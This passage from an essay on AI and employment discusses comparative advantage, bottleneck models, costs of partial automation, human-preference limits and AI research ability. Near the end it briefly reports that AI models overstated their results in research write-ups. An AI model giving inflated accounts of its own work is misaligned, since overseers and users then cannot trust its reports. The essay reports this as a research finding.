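Smith adds that everyone always has a comparative advantage in something, which is not quite true. A person who produced $400 as an engineer would be exactly a fifth as productive as the AI at both jobs and would have a comparative advantage in neither. That person would still add to the total, because a single unit of compute can't do two jobs at once. The argument depends more on compute being scarce than on people and AI having different strengths. If a second unit of compute had no more valuable use, the AI could use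 it to see the patient, and the two units would produce $3,000 without the person.

### A limit on AI alone

In the repost, Smith stresses that his essay argued only that plentiful jobs are possible, though many readers took it as a promise. The argument requires something that limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute meets this condition, because human brains don't use any. Energy and land don't, because people also need electricity, food and somewhere to live. If companies could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up its price until people could no longer afford enough of it, much as motor vehicles displaced horses. Smith now says the main economic danger is that data centres will take too much land and energy, and he favours some legal limit on them. Jobs would then depend partly on whether people kept enough political power to maintain the limit,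 which Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

Smith thinks a law may be unnecessary because turning energy into compute is so hard. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so Smith concludes that obstacles specific to compute are limiting its supply. But a factory that costs twice as much may produce far more than twice the computing power. *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Autor, 2026) reproduces the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that computation had become about 73 trillion times cheaper than calculation by hand. Chip factories may well be an obstacle, but their rising cost is poor evidence that compute will stay scarce.

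Another objection comes from the discussion of Maxwell Tabarrok's essay *AGI will not make labor worthless*. If an AI could do everything a person does while using fewer physical resources, people would have a comparative advantage "only in theory". Whoever controlled the resources that keep a person alive could get more work done by using them for AI instead. This assumes that the resources could be redirected to AI. Land used to grow wheat could hold solar panels or a data centre instead, although the wheat itself could not be converted.

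### Whether AI will always have something better to do

Technologists often tell Smith that compute will become so cheap that its opportunity cost won't matter. Smith answers that it will still matter however much AI there is, because more AI makes society richer and a richer society wants more from AI. The value of AI's best uses therefore keeps rising, which makes it increasingly wasteful to use AI for anything else.

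The weakness of this answer is that the opportunity cost of compute depends on the best use not yet filled, which may be worth far less than the best use overall. Suppose there are 1,000 engineering jobs worth $2,000 each, and each takes one unit of compute. With 500 units, every unit used to treat a patient leaves an engineering job undone. With 1,500 units, all the engineering gets done and 500 units are left for patients. Richer customers may think of new jobs worth $2,000, but to keep the opportunity cost that high, they would have to do so as fast as the supply of compute grows. The total value AI produces could rise every year while the value of one more unit of compute fell.

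Prices suggest that supply has been growing faster than demand. A May 2026 Econlib article cites a finding from Stanford's AI Index that running a system as good as GPT-3.5 became 280 times cheaper between 2022 and 2024, even though demand for AI grew enormously in those years. The article predicts that compute will stay scarce anyway, partly because chips are approaching a physical limit. Their transistor gates are about 48 nanometres apart, and the smallest possible gate is about 0.34 nanometres wide, the width of a carbon atom. The article concludes that density can improve only 140-fold, but that figure is a ratio of lengths. If transistors shrank that much in both directions, a chip could hold about 20,000 times as many. Transistors also barely shrank during the two years in which the price fell 280-fold, so most of that fall must have come from something else.

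Comparative advantage can also fail because working with people takes effort. Suppose an AI uses a tenth of a unit of compute to brief the human doctor before the appointment and check the notes afterwards. That compute could have produced $200 of engineering, which cancels out the value of the doctor's work. If Smith is right that AI's time becomes more valuable, handing work to people becomes more expensive too. Jobs that a person can do from start to finish without an AI's help are less exposed to this problem than jobs inside a mostly automated process.

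### Tasks that multiply

The argument from bottlenecks starts from how tasks depend on one another. The space shuttle *Challenger* had thousands of components, and it exploded because low temperatures caused one of them, the seals called O-rings, to malfunction. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, modelled production in which a mistake in any task can ruin the whole product. The quality of a task, q, is the share of the product's maximum value that remains after a worker has done that task. With n tasks, output is proportional to

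q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

If a product takes ten tasks and workers do each at a quality of 0.95, it keeps about 60% of its value. If nine tasks are done perfectly and nobody does the tenth, the product is worth nothing, even though 90% of the tasks are done. Kremer assumes that extra workers can't make up for lower quality, so a restaurant can't replace one good chef with two mediocre ones.

Because the qualities multiply, improving one task raises output more when the others are done well. If the qualities of all the other tasks multiply to 0.4, raising the last task's quality from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.04 to output. If they multiply to 0.9, the same improvement adds 0.09. Kremer uses this to explain why secretaries at major law firms earn more than those at local ones. A firm with excellent AI in all its other tasks would also pay more for a good person in the last one, or for a machine that did it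 better than that person.

Kremer also considers production in stages, where the best workers take the later stages because a mistake there ruins more valuable work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. If AI made fewer mistakes than people, then under this model people would take the early stages and AI the last one. Companies do the opposite when they have AI produce the work and a person check it at the end.

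### What a worker does with the time saved

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the "focus" mechanism. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* explains the mathematics. A worker with h hours and n tasks spends h/n hours on each and does it at a quality of a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines of quality θ take over k of the tasks, output goes from

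(ah/n)ⁿ

to

θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose a job has two tasks, the worker has one hour, and a is 1, so that the quality of a task equals the share of the hour spent on it. Without a machine, the worker spends half an hour on each task and output is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. If a machine does one task at a quality of 0.8, the worker spends the whole hour on the other and output is 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. If machines do both tasks, output is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, so the firm produces more by keeping the worker. Even a machine that did one task at a quality of 0.3, below the worker's earlier 0.5, would raise output from 0.25 to 0.3.

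The result changes as the machine improves:

| Machine quality | One task automated | Both tasks automated | What the worker adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.21 | −0.11 |

As the machine improves, a worker who shares the job with it appears more productive, since their joint output rises from 0.5 to 1. But the firm also loses less by replacing the worker. Once the machine is as good as the worker at their best, the worker adds nothing, and after that, keeping the worker on the job lowers output.

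The firm may replace the worker well before then, because workers have to be paid. Suppose output of 1 is worth $100 and each machine costs $1 an hour. At a machine quality of 0.8, the worker adds $16 and saves the $1 cost of the second machine, so the firm gains by keeping the worker only if the hourly wage is below $17. At 0.9, the wage has to be below $10. People can therefore lose a task they still do better than the machine.

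### Bottlenecks in a whole economy

Bottlenecks also affect how much an economy gains from AI. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) gives the example of corn. Farm machinery has cut the price of a pound of kernels to about 10 cents, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, because people still do much of the transporting, processing, packaging and selling. Money goes to the tasks that remain hard to automate. American businesses spend at most about 4% of GDP on computer equipment and software, even though computers now do an enormous amount of work.

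Jones and Tonetti (2025), whose work Autor summarises, put a number on this effect. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1. Software makes up about 2% of GDP. If σ is ½, the exponent is 1, and infinitely productive AI in software alone would raise GDP by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. With the same σ, automating half of the economy would double output, and automating 99% would increase it a hundredfold. The remaining 1% would still limit output, but society would be far richer than it is today.

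### The last tenth of a job

In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. In *The Last Ten Per Cent* (July 2026), Gans examines when the remaining tenth becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller one. A lawyer who spends all day on what used to be a tenth of the work can serve ten times as many clients. The same number of lawyers will therefore stay busy only if clients want ten times as much legal work, or if lawyers use the time to serve each client better.

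Lower prices and better service may attract new clients, but demand doesn't always grow enough to keep every worker employed. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* describes a firm whose ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each learns to make ten and customers still want only ten a day, the firm needs one worker, but if the price falls and customers want 200, it needs twenty. A bottleneck can make each remaining worker more valuable while most of their colleagues lose their jobs.

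Gans also considers which tasks disappear, drawing on work by Autor and Neil Thompson. If software takes over an accounting clerk's routine bookkeeping, the clerk is left with unusual cases and difficult clients. Fewer people can do that job, so pay may rise while employment falls. If software takes over the hardest part of a job instead, more people can do what is left, and pay may fall while employment rises. The share of tasks that AI can do doesn't determine which outcome occurs, so Gans recommends using that share only as a starting point. He warns that pay becomes harder to predict once a firm could credibly automate the whole job.

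Firms have a particular reason to automate the last task in a job. Suppose automating any one task costs $10 million. If nineteen other tasks still need a person, the firm spends the money and keeps paying the salary, whereas automating the only task left lets it stop paying the salary. A person who does only the last task may therefore be in a worse position than someone who still does twenty, even though that task is very valuable in Gans and Goldfarb's model. One reader of *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* concluded that office workers will become more and more valuable and then suddenly stop being valuable.

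### When partial automation costs less

Automating the last part of a job may not be worth the cost. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, compare the costs of leaving a task to people, automating part of it, and automating all of it. They start from the finding that AI becomes more accurate with more training data, larger models and more computing power, but each further improvement costs more than the last. Going from good to almost perfect can cost many times as much as becoming good. A firm that wants to minimise its costs may therefore stop partway and pay people to do the rest.

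Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year to inspect photographs of damaged cars. An AI that takes over 80% of the work costs $20,000 a year, one that takes over 95% costs $45,000, and one accurate enough to take over all of it costs $200,000. The middle column below shows the firm's total cost, including pay for the people who do the remaining work. The right-hand column shows the cost per firm if 100 such firms share one AI, ignoring the small cost of running it on each photograph.

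| Share automated | One firm alone | Each of 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 80% | $40,000 | $20,200 |
| 95% | $50,000 | $5,450 |
| All | $200,000 | $2,000 |

A firm on its own should automate 80% of the work, but firms that share the cost should automate all of it. Li and colleagues estimate a similar pattern for the United States. They studied 420 visual tasks, such as reading X-rays, and asked 3,778 people with relevant expertise how accurate the work has to be. If each firm develops its own system, it pays to automate work that accounts for only about 11% of the wages paid for these tasks, mostly through partial automation. If a supplier sells one system to every firm that does the same task, the share rises sharply, and the firms that adopt it typically leave people only a small part of the task.

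Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their model supports this for a firm that has to pay for its own specialised AI, but less so for general-purpose AI, whose developers already spread the cost over millions of users. The model also holds wages, the price of computing power and the set of tasks fixed, and it leaves out the value of AI doing better work than people. They argue that AI that matches people's work will become affordable before AI that does better, so this omission shouldn't distort the timing of automation. That is plausible if a firm buys accuracy one step at a time, but less so if a developer releases a model that already surpasses people at the task, because the firm then pays only to use it. The results come from computer vision, and the cost of accuracy may follow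 a different pattern in work such as law or strategy.

### Where the two arguments part

Both arguments conclude that people may keep working alongside very capable AI, but they fail under different conditions. The bottleneck argument fails once machines do every task as well and as cheaply as people. The comparative advantage argument still holds in that case, but it loses its force if AI becomes so plentiful that using it for one task no longer takes it away from a more valuable one, or if AI and people compete for the same scarce resources.

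Two equations in Autor's slides show that the value of human work depends heavily on which argument applies. In a simplified version of the first, output is the square root of the product of compute and hours of human work, so production needs both. As compute grows, people become the bottleneck and their work becomes more valuable. With 100 units of compute and 100 hours of work, output is 100, and one more hour adds about 0.5. With 10,000 units of compute and the same 100 hours, output is 1,000, and one more hour adds about 5.

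Once machines can do every task, total output is the sum of what people and compute produce. If an hour of human work does as much as a fifth of a unit of compute, as in Smith's example of the doctor, output equals compute plus a fifth of the hours worked. One more hour adds 0.2 whether there are 100 units of compute or 10,000. Human work is still useful because compute is limited, but an hour of it no longer adds more as the economy grows. In Autor's words, "it doesn't matter whether or not humans do this work".

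The bottleneck argument could suddenly stop applying, leaving only comparative advantage. Smith cites a model by Korinek and Suh in which people complement machines until machines can do every task, and then become poor substitutes for them. The AI Frontiers article bases its optimism mainly on the argument that people will keep doing bottleneck tasks, but acknowledges that this fails if no such tasks remain. A footnote then uses comparative advantage to argue that a shoemaker competing with machines would have to sell shoes for very little, but might still live well because machines would have made everything else cheap too.

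If AI surpasses people in every intellectual domain and does the work more cheaply, the remaining bottlenecks will be in physical work and in work for which people want a human. The AI Frontiers article lists hospital tasks that robots seem far from doing, such as inserting drips, changing bedsheets and moving patients. It also lists insurance appeals, which are mostly reading and writing, and which AI might take over much sooner. Bottlenecks could keep a nurse very useful, but an insurance lawyer would have to rely on comparative advantage, which could apply to intellectual work as long as compute was scarce.

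Comparative advantage alone doesn't determine what a person would earn. In Smith's example, the doctor would see patients for anything above the $50 they could make as an engineer, and is worth hiring for anything below $200. Total output is $2,200 whether the doctor gets $60 or $190. Smith expects a society made rich by AI to pay people well, but that is a prediction about demand and doesn't follow from comparative advantage. Econlib describes a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages move towards the cost of the compute that could do the same work. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to the writer David Oks, argues that Oks could be right about both comparative advantage and bottlenecks and still be wrong to tell ordinary people not to worry, because they might have jobs but earn less while the owners of capital take most of the gains.

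## The view that people will be wanted because they are human

Comparative advantage and bottlenecks decide who works when customers care only about the result and its price, but customers may also care who does the work. In a later essay on what paid work would remain for people, Susskind supposes that machines do every economically useful task more productively than people do. He argues that people would still have some tasks, partly because of comparative advantage and partly because people value how a result is produced as well as the result itself. Some prefer a human process, as a diner might prefer a meal cooked by a person. Others think that a human ought to do the task, as someone might object to a machine sentencing a prisoner. Susskind calls the resulting barriers to automation "preference limits" and "moral limits".

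### Beauty, achievement and empathy

Susskind gives three kinds of reason for preferring a human, one of which is aesthetic. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling, but they also marvel that a human painted it, and they might think less of an equally beautiful ceiling by a machine. People buy hand-tailored suits partly for the same reason.

Achievement reasons for wanting people come from the pleasure of watching them push against human limits. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, he wondered whether sponsors and journalists would lose interest in championship matches, and whether people would still play at all. He hoped that teams of people and machines would give chess a future, but ordinary chess survived without them. At the end of 2022, the *New York Times* reported that chess was more popular than at any time since the 1972 match between Bobby Fischer and Boris Spassky.

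Chess is a favourable example for this view because nobody needs the moves for anything outside the game. A stronger machine doesn't spoil a match between people, just as a motorcycle doesn't spoil a marathon. But a patient with a suspected tumour mainly wants to know whether it is cancer. People value science both for the human achievement and for the results. The physicist Leonard Susskind told Daniel Susskind (no relation) that Einstein's work is beautiful partly because of how Einstein arrived at it, starting from the simple observation that standing in an accelerating lift feels like standing in a gravitational field. That kind of admiration might keep an audience for human physicists, but an engineer correcting a satellite's clock needs only the right equations.

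In Susskind's view, empathy protects a job from automation only when people want the human contact itself, as when a dying person wants someone to understand their suffering. Many doctors, lawyers and teachers believe that the personal touch protects their jobs, but this protection is easy to overstate. People who used to chat with a cashier or an accountant now use automated checkouts and tax software, because they mainly wanted to pay for their shopping and file their tax returns.

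### Understanding a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is understanding what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is feeling it too. Software that recognises grief in a message and finds fitting words has something like cognitive empathy. Susskind thinks AI is often better than people at this, but has made no progress on affective empathy and will make none until someone builds a conscious AI.

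This argument assumes that today's AI feels nothing, which may well be true, but nobody knows how to test it. It also assumes that the human does feel something. A counsellor seeing an eighth client of the day may understand the client's grief without sharing any of it, so a client who wants shared feeling can't be sure of getting it from a person either. What clients will pay for depends on what they believe, so if they came to think that AI had feelings, it could compete with human counsellors even if they were wrong.

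At present most people seem to value something more when it comes from a person. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) ran nine studies in which 6,282 participants received replies to emotional situations in their own lives. AI had written all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Participants found the replies more empathic and supportive when they thought a person had written them. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care, which fits Susskind's distinction. According to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*, participants were willing to wait days or weeks for a person's reply when a chatbot would have answered at once.

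In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants chose whether a human or an AI would respond to them, then received a real reply from that source. In three of the four studies, they imagined situations such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. In the fourth, 148 people described six situations from their own lives. Participants chose a human 57% to 62% of the time on average, yet rated the AI replies as more empathic in all four studies. The AI replies scored about 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale when students wrote the human replies, but only about 0.2 points higher when the writers were trained crisis responders and other people picked for their skill.

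The preference for people is real but modest, since about four choices in ten went to AI even though choosing a human required nothing extra. But the humans in these studies were strangers who sent a single written message. Wenger and colleagues point out that a reply from someone the recipient already knows might be worth much more. The same might be true of a reply from an AI that the recipient has been talking to for months.

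### What people will pay for

In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work than for an AI equivalent. But they did not have to spend any money, and experiments with real money have given weaker results.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. They told half the participants that AI had written it and let the other half believe that Brown had. Halfway through, they stopped the story and asked how much of a 50-cent bonus participants would give up to read the ending, and how many minutes of typing they would do for it. Those who thought AI had written the story rated it lower, by 0.28 standard deviations. But the two groups' average offers differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, which could easily be chance.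 Even the 37% who said they would pay more for human writing did not offer significantly less for the AI version. (These readers were already in the middle of the story. The label might matter more when someone is deciding whether to start one.)

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, created a small market for computer games. In the first of their three studies, 296 people each designed three games by instructing an AI coding agent over three rounds. Another AI designed games alone, with one message to the same agent and no chance to test the result. Participants then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play one of these games instead of the plain version it was based on. On average, they offered 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the people's. In the later studies, games by 180 professionals, including game developers and graphic designers, also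 sold for less than the AI's.

Conlon and Schwardmann told only some buyers who had designed each game. Across the studies, the AI's games sold for 6.8 cents more when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents more when they did, a difference that could easily be chance. Buyers who didn't know couldn't tell human designs from the AI's, so they weren't already favouring people by guessing who had designed each game. The reported figures are still compatible with a premium for human design of up to about 6 cents, which would nearly cancel the AI's lead. Buyers also played each game for about a minute, and an AI had written the code for the human designs too, so none of the games was handmade in the way a suit can be.

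An experiment with art prints gave a different result. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes how he and Graelin Mandel had people bid for physical prints. Bidders valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when there were many, but an AI-made print only 21% more. (In a later interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that exclusivity made no difference to the price of the AI print.) Imas thinks people see AI work as something that anyone could reproduce, however few copies exist. If he is right, human origin adds most to the price of things that buyers want to be the only ones to own, which rarely include downloaded games or stories.

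Sellers of human work also need buyers to believe that a person made it. In *Beauty Is Human*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed an online test in which 11,123 people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-generated. People judged their favourite picture to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap also appeared when the favourite was AI-made. Even among those most hostile to AI art, at least a third named an AI picture as their favourite and believed that a person had made it. Without labels that buyers can trust, some of the money meant for human artists would be spent on AI work.

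### Preferences have a price and can change

Susskind's own objection to preference limits is that few people would choose a human whatever the price. A preference that always wins, however large the sacrifice, is called lexicographic because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. Most preferences give way when the sacrifice is large enough. A patient might pay $50 extra to see a human doctor but choose the AI if it cost $200 less or missed half as many cancers.

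The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* describes a survey by Simon Friis and James Riley of 2,357 American adults about automating a sample of 940 occupations. The survey asked first about AI as it is now, then about an AI that did each job better and more cheaply than people. Public support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%, but opposition did not soften for a small group of occupations that includes clergy, childcare workers and therapists. These answers concern an imagined AI, and Abel and Johnson's readers show that people may not act on such answers once they have to pay.

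Tastes can also change for other reasons. In 1979 the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote that a program able to compose great music would have to wander the world and experience loneliness, grief and joy for itself. Susskind replies that people might come to prize AI music because it draws on far more human experience than any composer could live through. But tastes could move towards human work instead. Researchers writing in Scientific American found that people have no strong automatic tendency to see AI art as better or worse than human art, and concluded that they learn their moral resistance to it over time. If so, what artists, critics and schools teach people about AI may affect demand as much as the quality of the work does.

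### Moral reasons for a human decision

A moral reason for having a human decide is stronger than a preference, because it applies even if nobody enjoys the arrangement. One such reason is responsibility. A surgeon who operates carelessly can lose a licence, go to prison and feel remorse, but it is unclear what anyone would achieve by punishing an AI. Somebody should therefore answer for an AI's decisions, but it doesn't follow that this person has to make them. The law already holds manufacturers liable for faulty brakes. And if a doctor has to sign diagnoses that only the AI can check, the doctor will take the blame for mistakes that no human could have caught.

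The philosopher John Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends human judges on other grounds. He thinks the debate about AI judges has focused too much on whether their decisions would conform to the law, and that the process matters too. This includes whether the judge's reasons can be explained, whether someone is answerable for the decision, and whether there is reciprocity between the judge and the person being judged. In a passage that Susskind quotes, Tasioulas describes a solidarity between the two that comes from both having a rational nature and being able to exercise it.

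Tasioulas acknowledges that these considerations don't by themselves show that AI should never replace a judge. The appeal to explanation is the weakest, as Susskind points out, because AI may come to explain its decisions better than human experts, who often can't put their own reasoning into words. Solidarity is harder for a machine to offer, but if it depends on being rational, a sufficiently advanced AI might qualify. A defender of human judges could instead base solidarity on what people share as vulnerable creatures, such as knowing what it is like to fear prison. In *Commentary on John Tasioulas, The Rule of Algorithm*, the Australian judge Kristina Stern (2024) reports that the prevailing view in most jurisdictions is that AI cannot and should not replace judicial decisions, "at least for the present".

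In government, the argument for keeping people rests on legitimacy. Citizens may accept a law they dislike because they had a vote and can remove the people who passed it. A wiser law imposed by a machine would lack that authority. Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, reply that automating officials' decisions can make citizens freer and more equal, because it reduces the power that some people have over others. For example, a benefits officer with wide discretion can refuse a claim out of spite, but a program that applies a published rule can't. This is persuasive about the officer, but whoever writes the rule and controls the program now has power over every claimant. Legitimacy is therefore a strong reason to keep elected people in charge of the rules, but a parliament can do that with a few hundred members while software takes over the work of thousands of officials.

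### When the machine decides better

Susskind tests a moral limit by asking whether results count in the reasoning behind it. Suppose human judges convict 20 innocent people in every 1,000 trials and an AI would convict 5. In a country with 100,000 trials a year, keeping human judges would mean 1,500 more wrongful convictions annually. Someone who values having a human judge but also thinks wrongful convictions matter must accept the AI once the gap in performance is large enough.

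Someone who believes a human must judge, whatever the results, can keep that belief indefinitely, but has to defend those 1,500 convictions to the people in prison. Susskind expects AI's improving results to test such beliefs. Many people say they hold them. According to Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), most American opponents of AI said their views wouldn't change even if it proved safe and beneficial. But they haven't yet had to give up much for this view, and it would be more impressive if a defendant held it and turned down the more accurate judge.

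A court could also let defendants choose a human judge. That would respect those who want one without imposing more wrongful convictions on everyone else. But human judges' jobs would then depend on a preference again, since enough defendants would have to want them.

### How many people could do such work

Imas thinks demand for human involvement could keep many people employed. He defines the "relational sector" as work in which the human is part of what the customer values, and includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality as well as art. These fields already employ nearly 50 million Americans. Imas expects that as machines make other goods cheap, people will have more to spend and will spend much of it on human services. A similar shift happened as farming fell from about 40% of American employment in 1900 to less than 2%. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri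 that attributes over three-quarters of such shifts between sectors to rising incomes.

The figure of 50 million includes everyone in these fields, and many of them, such as hotel laundry workers, have customers who may not care whether a human does the work. Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational, because nobody has systematically measured how much more customers would pay to have a human do each one.

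The economist Philip Trammell makes a more basic objection. People are hundreds of times richer than in the Middle Ages, and at any given time the rich spend more than the poor on goods that have to come from a human. Yet the share of spending that goes to human performers is still close to zero. Trammell thinks this is because inventors kept creating other things to buy. A medieval Mongolian who imagined unlimited horses, yurts and yogurt, but had no idea of cars or telephones, might have predicted that people would spend all their remaining money on singers. AI could speed up such inventions. Imas answers that people's share of total income may well fall, and claims only that human services will remain a substantial part of the economy. The disagreement is therefore largely about how fast new machine-made goods will appear, and data on today's spending isn't enough to predict that.

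The amount of work also depends on how many customers one person can serve. A chess champion can entertain a million viewers at once, so even a very popular game needs few professionals. Care and conversation need far more workers, but customers have limited time for them. If every adult bought two hours of individual attention a week from people who each worked forty hours, it would give one adult in twenty a full-time job.

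Much of this work would not be intellectual. Bathing a patient and serving coffee are relational in Imas's sense, but they are not done mainly by thinking. Teaching, therapy and judging do depend mainly on thinking, but AI could take that over and leave the human contact to people. Imas would still call a doctor's job relational if AI did everything except deliver the diagnosis and support the patient. But people might value human contact less when the person only passes on an AI's words. Rubin and colleagues' participants found a reply less empathic and less supportive when they suspected that AI had helped a person write it.

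### Being wanted and being good at something

Being wanted is different from being good at something, though some jobs require both. A chess champion has to be better than other people, but not better than a computer. A juror has to be human but needs only ordinary competence. A child in a school play wants their own parent in the audience. Asterisk's *After Work, We’ll Have Each Other* concludes that people would get relational jobs through personal connections rather than knowledge. That would suit people with many friends, but not those who are shy, new to a town or hard to like, some of whom now earn a good living from what they know.

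This view mainly supports one of the four senses of "useful", in which other people want or require someone's involvement whatever its quality. Sometimes they will also pay for it. The view doesn't imply that people would improve results, except where their presence is part of the result, as it is for someone who doesn't want to die alone. It also doesn't imply that people would have the satisfaction of being needed for their skill. A radiologist who spent ten years learning to read scans might keep a job because patients prefer to hear bad news from a person, even though the hospital now gives the scans to AI.

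## Whether AI can find good questions and tell which are worth pursuing

If people were better than AI at choosing what to investigate, the world would still need them for their skill, and not just for being human. The arguments from curiosity and from judgement both depend on people being better at this. A curious person adds little if AI would have asked the same question sooner, and a person who sets goals for AI is useful for their skill only if AI would have set worse ones. Researchers use "research taste" to mean skill at telling which questions, ideas and approaches are worth pursuing.

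Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's progress, divides research at a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI can automate each one. In most projects in any field, someone poses a question, proposes a method for answering it, carries out the method, and judges whether the result matters. Researchers have tested AI most thoroughly on carrying out a method, because success is easiest to measure at that step, and they know least about how well it poses questions.

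### Ideas before and after anyone tries them

In 2024, AI seemed to have overtaken experts at coming up with original ideas. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2024) recruited over 100 researchers who study how computers process language to write project ideas and to review ideas without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The reviewers rated the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible.

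A year later, the follow-up study *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025) had 43 researchers carry out ideas assigned to them at random, some by experts and some by the AI. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces both studies, gives the average change in each score:

| | AI's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
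| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before anyone tried the ideas, reviewers scored the AI's higher on effectiveness than the experts', 6.00 to 4.83. Afterwards the AI's ideas scored lower, 4.13 to 4.78, though a difference that small could be chance. Reviewers often have to guess how well an idea will work until they can see what the experiments found. The experts may have guessed better about their own ideas because they had run similar experiments and knew what tends to go wrong.

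Both studies used ideas from a 2024 model, so they are now mainly of historical interest. People also chose the topics, so the AI never had to decide which part of the field deserved attention. A more recent paper, *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026), compares the full range of ideas that AI produces with the range in papers by people. This can show that AI neglects certain kinds of idea, but not whether those kinds are the valuable ones.

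### Inventing a method

Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a method when people have already set the goal (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Agents had to find a new AI training technique that matched the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-developed technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The agents had never seen the SDPO paper, and they could spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

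OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the improvement that SDPO did, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2% (Owen, 2026). The models also overstated these results in their write-ups, so they were poor judges of what they had found. Two newer models did better but still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about SDPO, so their results are better evidence of how well they could use a known technique than of whether they could invent one.

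The test compared the models with SDPO, a published success, but many people who look for better training methods find nothing worth publishing. A typical researcher with the same goal and budget might also have fallen far short. The test therefore shows that these models could not match one human success, but not that they were worse than most people in the field.

### Recognising when a question has an answer

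In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents research questions and left the rest of the work to them. The questions were the central ones from two papers that were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' write-ups.

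The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed earlier work, repaired faulty computing set-ups and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help. They also came up with hypotheses similar to the authors' original ones. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents were bad at judging whether they had tested an idea fairly. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or made-up data. One agent tried a few warning signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

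In fifteen rounds of revision, the AI reviewer built into the agents' set-up never recommended acceptance, and it found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it listed the serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the project. An experienced researcher might have recognized which of the listed faults was fatal.

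Two projects are a small sample, and the human reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the papers. However, when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in nearly all the same ways. AI has also improved since then. In a November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), of the evaluation group METR, reported that the skills AI needs for AI research are advancing fast and getting harder to measure.

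### Who did what in two mathematical results

AI has been much better at finding methods in mathematics, as the famous problems it solved in 2026 show. One less famous problem concerns networks. Suppose a telephone company knows the cost of laying a cable between any two neighbouring towns and wants the cheapest set of cables that connects every town. Computer scientists call this set a minimum spanning tree, and for decades they looked for a method of finding it that makes no random choices and takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network.

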